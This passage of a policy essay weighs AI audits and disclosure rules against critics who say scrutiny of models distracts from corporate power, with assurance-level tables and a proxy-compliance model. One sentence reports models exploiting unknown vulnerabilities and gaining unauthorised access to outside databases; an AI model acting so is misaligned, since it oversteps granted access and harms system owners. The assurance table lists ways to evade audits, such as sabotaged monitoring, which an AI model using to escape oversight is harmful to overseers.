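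| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams; tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; tests of the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

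The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word. At AAL-2, they check a good deal for themselves, but they assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They could rerun some of Halden's 1,000 requests and confirm that customers are using the same model that Halden tested, but they would probably miss a second model that Halden had carefully hidden. An AAL-3 auditor should find that model if training it took enough computing power.

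AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Auditors might destroy sample chips to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report unexplained computing. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this level to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. A leading developer could easily afford any of these, but nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. For now, even the best audit assumes that the company is fairly honest, which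 is a problem because part of the case for auditing is that companies' own statements can't be trusted.

### Trust but verify

Governments also have to decide what to do while the methods are still immature. Newsom faced this choice in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required safeguards and outside audits. An analysis for the California Assembly says he acknowledged the risks but stressed what it calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

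*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), presents a California law as a way to regulate frontier AI companies when they hold much of the technical expertise. The state lets the companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and what they learn informs the next round of rules. On this view, disclosure is valuable even if it never embarrasses anyone, because lawmakers need the information.

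The argument has become more urgent since the law passed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call the law a first step and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

California's law, however, relies much more on trust than on verification, since it requires no outside audit. If the developers' summaries are selective, the state could base its next law on the companies' view of the risk, with more confidence than before. The plan works only if officials can check at least some of the claims themselves. It also depends on the legislature revisiting the subject. Otherwise the law, which Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe as "evidence-generating" in *California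 Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, could become a permanent substitute for the rules it was meant to inform.

The Carnegie report and the auditing proposal are not entirely independent, because Conrad Stosz and Dean Ball contributed to both. Ball has since joined OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic.

### Who should receive the information

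The Marquand book argues that the public should see the results, and ends with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people in democracies need public information to work together for the common good. Metaxa hopes that lawmakers will require public audits wherever organisations use AI for high-stakes decisions, and that regulators will make companies give auditors their data. The 1984 airline rule came close to this ideal because anyone could ask how a system ranked flights.

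Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give the government the central role, because its officials have to verify the claims and write the next rules.

These choices affect which mechanisms can work. A confidential report can discipline managers and help a regulator build a case, but customers can't act on a finding they never see. The auditing proposal also lets companies fix problems before the results come out. That makes the product safer sooner, though readers of the summary may never learn that managers had ignored a problem for a year.

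Part of the disagreement comes from the kinds of harm each group has in mind. Publishing SABRE's sorting criteria endangered nobody, whereas publishing a way past a model's biological-weapons filter might endanger people. But the auditing proposal also covers emotional dependence and self-harm, where there is usually much less reason to keep findings secret. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot needs those findings at least as much as the company's board does.

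## The case that scrutiny of models shields corporate, financial and political power

The auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues deliberately leaves out structural risks, such as AI's effects on the whole economy. Some critics, many of them sociologists and policy researchers, would call this omission typical. They argue that scrutiny of models draws attention and effort away from the corporate, financial and political power behind them. If this displacement argument is right, a developer could publish excellent system cards and pass every audit while its owners and business partners gained unaccountable influence over markets and governments.

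### From "false hope" to missing courts

An early version of this argument appears in danah boyd's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (2016), her remarks for a roundtable at the European Parliament. The technology researcher, who founded the institute Data & Society, said that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope". She thought it was technically unworkable and obscured the real politics.

Her technical example was Heartbleed, a flaw that entered a widely used piece of security software, OpenSSL, in 2011. Nobody noticed it until 2014, even though anyone could read the code, hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it, and plenty of businesses wanted it to be secure. Facebook's News Feed posed a different problem because it chooses posts by comparing each user's behaviour with other people's. The algorithm would reveal very little without the data, and handing over the data would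 violate users' privacy.

Her political example was scheduling software for shops. Retailers tell programmers to spread out labour as efficiently as possible, and workers end up with erratic hours and double shifts without sleep. Publishing the code would only confirm that the software does what the retailer ordered. The workers object to the goal the retailer chose and to who has the power to change it. This example supports her case better than Heartbleed does, because somebody eventually found the flaw in OpenSSL, but reading the scheduling code would not fix the schedules.

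In 2016 boyd still approved of technical work on fairness. She praised computer scientists who had adjusted the training data for hiring software so that the software couldn't infer race or gender from other details. She thought they succeeded because US employment law had already defined equal opportunity. She wanted people to agree on values first and then hold the builders to them.

Gansky and McDonald, in *CounterFAccTual* (2022), were much harsher about such research. They criticized the academic community around FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, especially for its enthusiasm for documentation, such as nutrition-style labels for datasets and fact sheets for AI services. They called this "metadata maximalism" and said its supporters expect developers who fill in the forms to become more careful, buyers who read them to choose better products, and people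 harmed by a system to be able to use them to get justice.

Gansky and McDonald think all three expectations are unrealistic. Developers can act on their new scruples only as far as their employer's business model allows. Buyers may never see the documents, because data brokers merge datasets and remove the record of where each part came from. They do this because the record would show competitors how to copy the product. A credit score is then used in hiring and housing decisions with no account of what went into it.

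Gansky and McDonald's strongest evidence concerns the courts. A 2017 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got inadequate or no legal help for 86% of the civil legal problems they reported. Government and nonprofit services provide about one lawyer for every ten thousand lower-income people. Gansky and McDonald write that giving a harmed person good documentation in these conditions "only informs them of their helplessness".

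The same objection applies to model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues also hoped would help people seek remedies. Lost records are less of a problem for frontier developers, who publish cards on their own websites. But a tenant turned down by a screening service may not know which company's model the service uses, and probably has no lawyer who could find out.

Gansky and McDonald mainly argue that documents are useless without institutions that can act on them, and they accept that documents could help once such institutions exist. They want due process for the people a system affects, enforceable duties for the companies that deploy it, and representatives for those who can't speak for themselves. They also argue that concentrating on how to build a system well leaves no room to ask whether it would be just even if it worked perfectly, and that this focus "channels moral energy away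 from other more fundamental reforms".

### Moving beyond audits

The AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, took up that last claim a year later. In a chapter of *AI Now 2023 Landscape* on moving "beyond audits", Kak and Myers West (2023) treat audits, impact assessments and researchers' access to company data as a single policy package. They argue that this package, with the industry's encouragement, is "displacing structural approaches that would require more fundamental changes".

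According to the AI Now Institute, companies can accept transparency and audit rules because these regulate procedure. Companies must inspect, document and report, but they rarely have to stop doing anything. If a law requires a social media platform to assess every year whether its targeted advertising harms teenagers, the platform can pay for the assessment, publish it and keep running the ads. A ban on targeting teenagers would cost it the revenue from those ads.

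As evidence of the industry's preferences, the chapter quotes a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, who told a House hearing in 2022 that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks. It also lists auditing tools and initiatives that Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and others had launched. This shows that companies prefer procedures to prohibitions, but not that they welcome compulsory audits, since the Chamber was asking for voluntary measures.

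Relying on transparency and audits also moves work from companies to people with far less money. Laws that give researchers access to data assume that enough researchers have the time and skill to find the harms. These laws also let platforms decide who counts as a researcher, or object that a request is too burdensome. In 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

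Despite the chapter's title, AI Now called greater visibility into these systems valuable and credited outside audits, such as ProPublica's, with galvanising campaigns against harmful AI. But it objected to broad audits with no agreed standard of harm. It preferred inspections by regulators checking for a specific violation, as when Australia's competition authority examined the ranking algorithm of Trivago, a travel website. It also saw promise in "governance audits", which require a company to document who makes decisions and how. The Illinois audit partly resembles these because it includes an assessment of internal controls.

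In the summary of AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report* (2023), Kak and Myers West say that some popular policies fail to address differences in power and "should be abandoned", though the summary doesn't name audits. One of the report's four priorities is to make companies demonstrate that they are not doing harm, so that the public doesn't have to keep finding the harm afterwards. Checking what companies present would still require some kind of examination.

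The AI Now Institute has continued to call for both confronting corporate power and independent oversight. Its *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) says that the public can't meaningfully hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of the largest firms. In September 2026, the institute's *Related Press* page listed an article in Nature by its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who called for independent oversight and meaningful penalties like those in aviation and banking. That month its co-executive director, Amba Kak, asked for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

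### Network power

Over the same years, boyd became more worried about critics themselves. In a 2024 interview, published as boyd and Doyuran's *A Sociology of Dragons* (2025), she said that academics too were "being enrolled in the AI inevitability narrative", meaning that they had begun to argue as if the industry's predictions were settled. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026), presented at FAccT that June, developed this worry into the fullest statement of the displacement argument.

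In this argument, "the Project of AI" means an effort by wealthy financiers and companies to rearrange markets, infrastructure and politics in their own favour, with the technology as one part of it. This idea of power comes largely from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire. Castells thought the greatest power in an information society belongs to people who can build and connect networks, because they can draw everyone else into their own plans. These networks consist of relationships among powerful people as well as the wires and signals that carry information.

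In AI, the networks also include buildings and hardware. Vertesi and colleagues point out that companies trade chips, access to data centres and model training almost like currencies, although nobody regulates them as money. Suppose a cloud company invests in Halden, partly in the form of computing time. Halden agrees to train its models in the investor's data centres, and the investor sells those models to its own customers. Each company now has a stake in the other's success, and a start-up without data centres may have to rent them from Halden's investor. Halden's system card could leave all of this out and still be completely accurate.

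The companies compete, sometimes fiercely, but Vertesi and colleagues draw on economic sociology to argue that dominant firms can do so while maintaining a market order that benefits all of them. Newcomers still depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing, tools and investment, and add to those firms' profits. For the same reason, they also doubt that chief executives are the right people to pursue. A chief executive who has taken investors' money answers to a board, often made up of those investors' representatives, and most of the important deals are made out of sight.

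### Five decoys

Vertesi and colleagues call a topic or activity a decoy if it helps this project by misdirecting people. Some decoys are deliberate, but well-meaning critics create others. Vertesi and colleagues describe five decoys, which the table summarises.

| Decoy | What people argue about | What they overlook, according to the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ontological | What AI is, and what it can or should do | How the vague label attracts money and spreads AI into new sectors |
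| Inevitability | When the promised future will arrive, and which country will win the race | How the prediction justifies investment and state support now |
| Disruption | How many jobs AI will replace | Companies using AI as a pretext for ordinary restructuring and moving work abroad |
| Safety | Whether models are safe, and whether they might destroy humanity | Companies presenting themselves as the best people to manage the danger |
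| Regulatory | How governments should regulate the technology | Established companies shaping the rules to strengthen their own position |

Vertesi and colleagues use "decoy" in both the magician's sense of something that makes the audience look in the wrong place and the hunter's sense of something that draws prey closer. They think critics who chase a decoy miss the important deals and also help the industry grow.

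Critics of AI can help shield corporate, financial and political power in several ways. From 2023, many academics and civil society groups had to present their work as contributing to AI, or criticising it, to win grants. Their applications added to the impression that AI was the subject that mattered. Companies and researchers also invite affected communities to help design systems. The participants may make a system less biased, but by taking part they accept that somebody will build it, and they get no say over where capital is invested. Safety research can calm public fears and create a market for products that seem safer. All of these people may be doing honest and useful work.

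The regulatory decoy is the most relevant to disclosure and audits. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would issue a limited number of licences to model developers and set safety rules. Vertesi and colleagues compare him with the railroad tycoons, who found that laws they helped to write could protect them from newcomers. They add that Altman later went along with President Trump's order to remove barriers to American AI. They also criticise the EU's AI Act for assuming companies can correct complicated social harms by designing better products, and for often letting them assess their own risks.

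The industry has since made similar proposals. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. If Vertesi and colleagues are right, we should expect the companies to influence the tests and everyone else to spend years arguing about the scores. But a company that sincerely wanted good tests would also offer to help design them, so we can't tell from its support alone whether the proposal is a decoy.

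This difficulty affects the whole theory. Vertesi and colleagues count something as a decoy regardless of who created it or why. They say that even attention to suicides assisted by chatbots, which they call a reprehensible harm, becomes part of the Project of AI. Showing that a particular audit law was a decoy would require evidence of what its supporters would otherwise have done, or evidence that the law left the industry stronger. The paper is theoretical and doesn't try to provide either for any one law.

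### What moves when somebody inspects a part

The paper's most practical argument is that companies can evade scrutiny because the industry is a network. They can move labour, money, data or responsibility out of the part that somebody is examining. "Inspect one contributing node," according to the paper, "and other capacities for action recede out of view."

Firms can move data-processing work between countries to exploit gaps in regulation. They can also change how they classify themselves. Facebook avoided media regulation by arguing that it was not a broadcaster, and Uber's status as a "transportation network company" helped it escape cities' existing rules.

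Halden could do something similar without lying to anyone. It might hire a contractor abroad to label its training data, put its newest data centre in a separate company that its investors own, and let a partner run the version of the model with the weakest filters. An auditor's report on Halden could then be accurate but miss most of what matters. Legislators can block some of these moves, as the state laws do by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates when deciding whether it is large enough to regulate. But they have to anticipate each move, and the company can keep inventing new ones.

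### The alternatives

Vertesi and colleagues want governments to act on the relationships between companies and on the money behind them. They suggest higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement, and an end to the tax loopholes that let investors hoard wealth. They also point to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which labels certain large companies and products "gatekeepers" and regulates how they deal with others. They see it as a better model than the AI Act because it targets market power, although they note that the EU mainly wants European companies to build their own AI industry.

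They recommend that researchers follow the construction of data centres, the influence of venture capital and company boards, and the movement of data, workers and money between countries. They doubt that any single discipline, including law, will supply the solution.

They list the tax and antitrust measures in a single sentence and don't estimate what any of them would achieve. Their argument about evasion also applies to these measures. A company that can move data-labelling to another country can often move profits there too. If an antitrust court blocks a company from buying a rival, the company may still be able to hire the rival's staff and license its technology. Structural remedies may still work better than audits, but companies in a network that can adapt to inspection will presumably try to adapt to taxation.

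### The argument in four premises

These critics don't set out the displacement argument step by step. As an argument about attention, it needs four premises:

1. People who want to restrain AI companies have limited attention and political effort.
2. Scrutiny of models uses up a substantial part of both.
3. Structural action suffers as a result.
4. Structural action would achieve more than the scrutiny does.

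Suppose a state senator has time to sponsor only one technology bill this year and chooses an audit requirement for frontier models. Her choice takes effort away from structural action only if she, or the campaigners who helped her, would otherwise have worked on something like an antitrust bill. If the alternative was a bill on phones in schools, the audit requirement displaced nothing structural. An audit could even help structural action by turning up evidence that an antitrust lawyer could use. Only evidence about how people spend their time and money can therefore settle the first three premises.

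Whether structural action would achieve more depends on the harm. Testing Halden's model won't reduce the company's market power, just as the rules on SABRE's display left American and United with significant market power. But breaking Halden into three companies would leave three developers able to train a model that helps someone build a weapon, and competition might push each to release it sooner. Vertesi and colleagues call the political and economic layer "the most pressing, urgent issue" connected with AI. A reader who worries more about weapons could accept everything they say about attention and still put audits first.

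Vertesi and colleagues also argue that scrutiny strengthens the industry if it reassures people, who then invest, buy and stop protesting. This would hold even if campaigners had unlimited time and attention. The argument requires scrutiny to produce more trust than the companies deserve. An audit that exposed a serious failure and led customers to leave would have the opposite effect.

### Insufficient or harmful

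The displacement argument has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that scrutiny of models isn't enough, because even perfect scrutiny would leave the power behind the models untouched. The strong version is that scrutiny does harm, by crowding out better measures or by making the industry look more accountable than it is.

A legislator who accepts only the weak version has no reason to oppose the Illinois audit, because she can support it and then ask for a tax bill as well. If she accepts the strong version, she might oppose the audit even if it cost nothing.

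In 2016 boyd mostly defended the weak version, and so does the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so anyone assessing its harms must look at the organisation and politics around it. An auditor could accept this and simply examine more than the algorithm.

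AI Now's chapter makes the strong claim that audits are displacing structural measures, but it also recommends better kinds of inspection. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that scrutiny can do harm in another way, because mistaken assumptions behind technical verification create loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the process too much. They recommend more rigorous verification, including some that isn't technical, so they don't share the view that verification distracts from something better.

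Vertesi and colleagues are the hardest to classify. They say that they "do not wish to denigrate important work" on AI and society, and that their concern is the risk of mistaking a decoy for accountability, which sounds like the weak version of the case. But they also say that decoys contribute to the industry's power. If so, some of the researchers they are addressing are doing damage, however good their intentions. In *New Paper Alert* (2026), a blog post announcing the paper, boyd put the argument more simply: "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances". Taken literally, this means only that such work fails.

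The weak version is much easier to defend than the strong one, which needs evidence that the world would be better with less scrutiny. The weak version needs only one important form of power that scrutiny of models can't reach, and Halden's deal with the cloud company is an example.

### Proxy compliance

A mathematical model published in July 2026 helps to separate the two versions. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) try to explain why AI companies produce so many documents and test results while the harms continue. In their model, a vendor sells an AI system to a customer, such as a hospital. The vendor decides how easy to make the system to check and how much to do to reduce harm (mitigation). The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor expects a penalty only if there is harm and usable evidence of it.

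Once the hospital has reorganised its work around the system, it can't easily switch to another. Its threat to leave is no longer credible, so evidence of a fault is less useful to it, and it monitors less. The regulator then gets less evidence, and the vendor has less reason to reduce harm. The vendor documents exactly what the purchasing rules require, because documenting more would cost money and help the regulator catch it. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

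Until the vendor has eliminated the harm, it chooses this amount of mitigation:

mitigation = (size of penalty ÷ cost of mitigation) × (H + Δ)

H is the pressure created by evidence from the vendor's documents and the customer's monitoring. Δ is the pressure created by independent audits that the vendor can't block. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing.

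| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit (Δ) | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to switch, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0% |

Making it easier to switch helps, but even with no barriers to switching, the same equations give a 21% chance of harm. An audit with a Δ of about 0.42 would eliminate the harm however hard it was to switch. Burnat and Davidson prove more generally that strong enough independent audit rights end proxy compliance at any level of lock-in. They call audit rights the strongest single lever in the model. Compulsory incident reporting and liability for actual harm also work, because the vendor can't weaken either by making its system harder to check.

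The model therefore supports the weak version of the displacement argument for documents that the vendor controls, since a vendor can satisfy every paperwork rule and still leave a 37% chance of harm. It counts against the strong version, because independent scrutiny fixes the problem. But the numbers are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can also become proxy compliance. If the vendor has captured the auditor, or the auditor treats the audit as a formality, Δ stays close to zero regardless of how many reports the auditor signs.

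Their model also has a single vendor and takes the penalties and purchasing rules as given. It can't represent a company that uses its wealth to get the penalties reduced, or one that becomes more powerful because it passed an audit. Vertesi and colleagues worry about exactly those companies, so the model can't show that their concern is wrong.

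## The case that scrutiny of models remains necessary

Someone can agree that AI companies have too much power and still want outsiders to test their models. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Vertesi and colleagues, so anyone answering them has to piece the case together from work that is mostly about other things, such as how to draft an audit law or what investors need to know. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) comes closest in spirit to a reply. It argues that powerful actors capture AI evaluations and game them in their own favour, but its remedy is a different kind of evaluation, in which regulators provide places for the people concerned to assess a tool for a particular local use, reassess it regularly and contest the decisions.

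Four arguments support this position, and they don't all support the same kind of scrutiny.

### Structural remedies need facts

A court won't break up a company without some account of what the company did. Some of the relevant facts may be about its product, such as what the product does and what its maker knew. If nobody has examined the product, those facts may not exist in a form that a court, a competition authority or a legislature can use. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, make the general point that governments need information about a company's effects on society and the economy to make good policy and enforce it. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope consults for it.)

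Suppose the cloud company that invested in Halden sells Halden's assistant to businesses, and the assistant keeps recommending the investor's services even when a rival's are cheaper. A competition authority could show this by asking the assistant the same purchasing questions thousands of times, much as rival airlines recorded SABRE's search results. The investor is using its market power through the model, so testing the model is part of the antitrust case.

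However, many structural measures don't require evidence about how models behave. A legislature can raise taxes on capital gains without it. An authority that wants to block a merger mostly needs data on market shares, prices and contracts, which it can usually demand. A critic could conclude that the argument supports well-funded investigators rather than routine audits.

But investigators can seize only records that exist. If Halden never tested whether its model helps people break into networks, it has no test log to hand over, and its managers can truthfully say that they didn't know. Unless the law requires the test, a cautious lawyer might even advise Halden against running it.

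Proposals vary widely in what officials could do with a bad result. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verifiers, compares several in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. One, GAAIA, would let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic's would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Even the toughest of these powers would not change Halden's owners or contracts. Facts about models seem to lead more easily to restrictions on a product than to structural remedies, as happened with SABRE.

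### Harms that don't depend on the owner

A model that can guide someone through an attack on a hospital's network can do so whether shareholders, a university or a government ministry owns it. If some harms come from a model's abilities or errors, changing its owner won't remove them, and somebody has to test the model to find them. Tech Policy Press compares AI with medicines, which drug companies must put through clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules. A drug from a small non-profit laboratory can be as toxic as one from a drug company.

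An AI system can need checking even when the agency using it has no shareholders. The studies that Birhane and colleagues collected include work on the models that the US tax agency uses in tax audits and on algorithms used in child welfare. Police forces increasingly use AI in investigations, and *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) raises concerns about its accuracy and fairness. Public agencies often buy such systems from companies, so these cases don't show what a fully public developer would build.

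The evidence from private developers is less helpful. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists safety failures in 2026 at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so no single company's owners can explain them all. But all three are large companies competing for many of the same customers, and a small or publicly owned developer might have avoided some of these failures.

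Ownership can also affect how likely a harm is, even if it doesn't change what a model can do. Tech Policy Press describes companies that race to ship products and satisfy investors while deciding whether those products are safe. A publicly owned developer might wait six months before releasing the same model, or never train it. On this view, governments should remove the pressure to rush instead of inspecting the models it produces. A defender of testing can accept most of this, because even a patient developer needs some way to find out when a model is safe enough to release.

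### One developer becomes five

No government has broken up a frontier developer, so there is no direct evidence of how a breakup would affect these risks. Suppose a court splits Halden, which has $2 billion in annual revenue, into five independent companies. Each gets a copy of the flagship model's weights and a fifth of the staff, chips and customers.

| Risk | After the break-up | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
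| High prices and power over suppliers | Shrinks | Customers and suppliers have five companies to choose from |
| Political influence | Shrinks, unless the five lobby together | Each company has less money |
| Help with hacking, and biased or false answers | Stays the same at first | All five run the same model |
| Theft of weights | Probably grows | Thieves have five targets |
| Rushed releases | Probably grows | Each company has four new rivals |

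If thieves have an independent 2% chance each year of copying the weights from each of the five companies, they have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of getting them from at least one. The risk could be lower if each company is a less tempting target, or higher because each would have only a fifth of Halden's security staff.

The evidence that competition weakens safety is only suggestive. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Competition may have been one reason, but the companies could have decided that some protocols were useless. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company lower its safety standards if a rival releases first. If Halden's framework had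 a similar clause, each successor would have four more rivals whose releases could trigger it.

Competition could also make test results less reliable. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns of feedback loops that undermine evaluations once companies compete on the results. Halden's successors would start with identical products, so a slightly better safety score might be one of the few things they could advertise. A company could easily get one by training its model on the test questions.

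A break-up could also remove legal scrutiny. Each of the five new companies would have about $400 million in revenue, below the states' $500 million threshold. None would have to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, hire an auditor until its revenue grew enough or legislators lowered the threshold.

On the other hand, customers could leave a careless company more easily, which reduced harm in Burnat and Davidson's model. The five companies would also have the skill and motive to find each other's faults. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk called for leading American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release. Fortune (2026) points out that most people who understand frontier safety work for the developers, so this testing would use expertise that is hard to find elsewhere. But a rival also has a reason to exaggerate the faults it finds.

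The break-up therefore reduces Halden's market power but leaves more companies whose models need testing. A different remedy could have a different result. If the tax measures that Vertesi and colleagues propose greatly reduced investment in AI, companies might train fewer powerful models, which could also reduce the risks from weapons and hacking.

### People who need proof now

Suppose the police arrest a man because software matched his face to a blurry video. Before his trial, he needs to know how often the software misidentifies people in such images, and a law that breaks up the company that made it in five years won't help him. This argument for scrutiny depends on somebody being able to produce the evidence in time and on a court or agency acting on it.

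Gansky and McDonald's objection that proof is of little use to people without lawyers is weaker in criminal cases, because American courts must provide a lawyer for defendants who face prison and can't afford one. Their figures concerned civil problems, where the objection still applies, for example to a tenant turned down by screening software.

Audits can be slow too, as the Illinois timetable shows, which is a harder problem for the argument. A journalist or academic who can query a product may be able to test it in weeks. The need for speed therefore supports protecting outsiders who test without permission more than it supports annual compliance audits.

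What auditors look for also matters. The arrested man would learn nothing about facial recognition from a yearly check of Halden's plans for preventing biological attacks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which supports outside assessment, has noted that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

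Companies sometimes publish evidence of present harm themselves. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe a September 2026 report in which Anthropic listed misuse it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Few of the people monitored could have discovered this on their own. But Anthropic decided what to include, and it wrote the report to help governments, security teams and other developers, who may have no interest in helping the people under surveillance.

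### Auditing contracts and incentives

The displacement argument is strongest if scrutiny stops at the model, but auditors can also study the people and institutions around a system. Birhane and colleagues call such studies "ecosystem audits". In one, researchers held workshops with child welfare workers and families affected by the algorithms. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to report who in management and on the board is responsible for risk, because some readers need to know about the corporation more than about the model.

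Contracts can be especially revealing. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on auditing in the Global South, warns of "accountability without an addressee" and of buyers who depend on a single vendor. For example, a health ministry might buy a chatbot from a local firm that rents the model from Halden, which runs it on its investor's servers. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, each supplier can blame the next. An auditor who reads the contracts can see who promised what, and the ministry can require in its next contract that duties pass down the whole chain.

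An auditor inside Halden might learn that the investor receives unfinished models with weaker filters, or that managers' bonuses depend on the launch date. Rubio-Licht reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies. Such access should make these discoveries more likely, though Amodei wants the evaluators to verify safety practices and commitments, not to study who owns the company.

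To hold Halden to account for its power, an auditor needs access to the contracts, a standard to judge them by and someone outside the company to receive the findings. The standard may be the hardest part. The auditor could report that Halden rents all its chips from a company that also owns 30% of it, but couldn't call this a breach unless a rule or a contract limits such dependence.

AI companies may also control how they are evaluated. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), terms of access, computing programmes and benchmarks help determine who can produce credible knowledge about AI and "whose knowledge counts". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members have industry ties through donors and former jobs. Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's independence guidelines can't stop an evaluator from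 softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

This is a serious objection to audits that a company commissions and pays for. It is much weaker against audits by a competition authority with its own budget and the legal power to demand documents. But such an audit would closely resemble the investigation of corporate power that the critics want.

### What defenders concede

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", which is close to the "illusion of accountability" that Vertesi and colleagues fear. CDT has also warned about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) adds that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations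 or on assessors they choose.

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but only if it meets eight conditions. It also concedes that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote both CDT articles, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing needs four things if it is to change companies' behaviour. The table applies these to Halden and compares them with the Illinois law.

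| What Bogen asks for | What it could mean for Halden | What Illinois provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement standards | Testers agree how many times to try each hacking request | The developer's own framework sets the thresholds |
| Channels for reporting failed checks | A regulator and major customers hear about the 20 requests that worked | The public and officials get a redacted report |
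| Mandatory fixes | Halden must repair the filter before release | The auditor recommends improvements |
| Clear responsibilities | A rule says whether Halden or its customer must maintain the filter | Duties fall on the developer |

Some defenders have begun to design the missing parts. At the 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, a researcher named Ghosh presented a process for reporting flaws in AI systems, based on how security researchers report software flaws. It includes a procedure for adjudicating reports, so the developer wouldn't necessarily have the last word on whether a flaw was real.

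Only the first of Bogen's four items is about measuring models. The other three are about who learns the result and who must act on it, so CDT already accepts that examining models isn't enough. A defender who accepts these conditions should also admit that some audits aren't worth having, because a company could use the certificate to reassure people while fixing nothing.

### Necessary for which kinds of accountability

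Some kinds of accountability don't require scrutiny of models. A tax authority can penalise Halden for hiding profits, and a labour court can make it pay its data labellers properly, without anyone looking at the model. Even when a model causes harm, holding the company accountable doesn't always require testing the model. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, the patient's lawyer may need little more than the conversation and the medical records, particularly where the law makes a company liable for harm even if it wasn't careless.

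Scrutiny of models is much harder to do without when a harm is visible only across many cases. A 52-year-old whose job application fails can't tell from one rejection that the software marks down everyone over 50. Somebody has to test the software or compare the results of many applicants. Some harms are also so severe that models should be examined before the first one occurs. After an attack with a biological weapon, a lawsuit would come too late for the people killed, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

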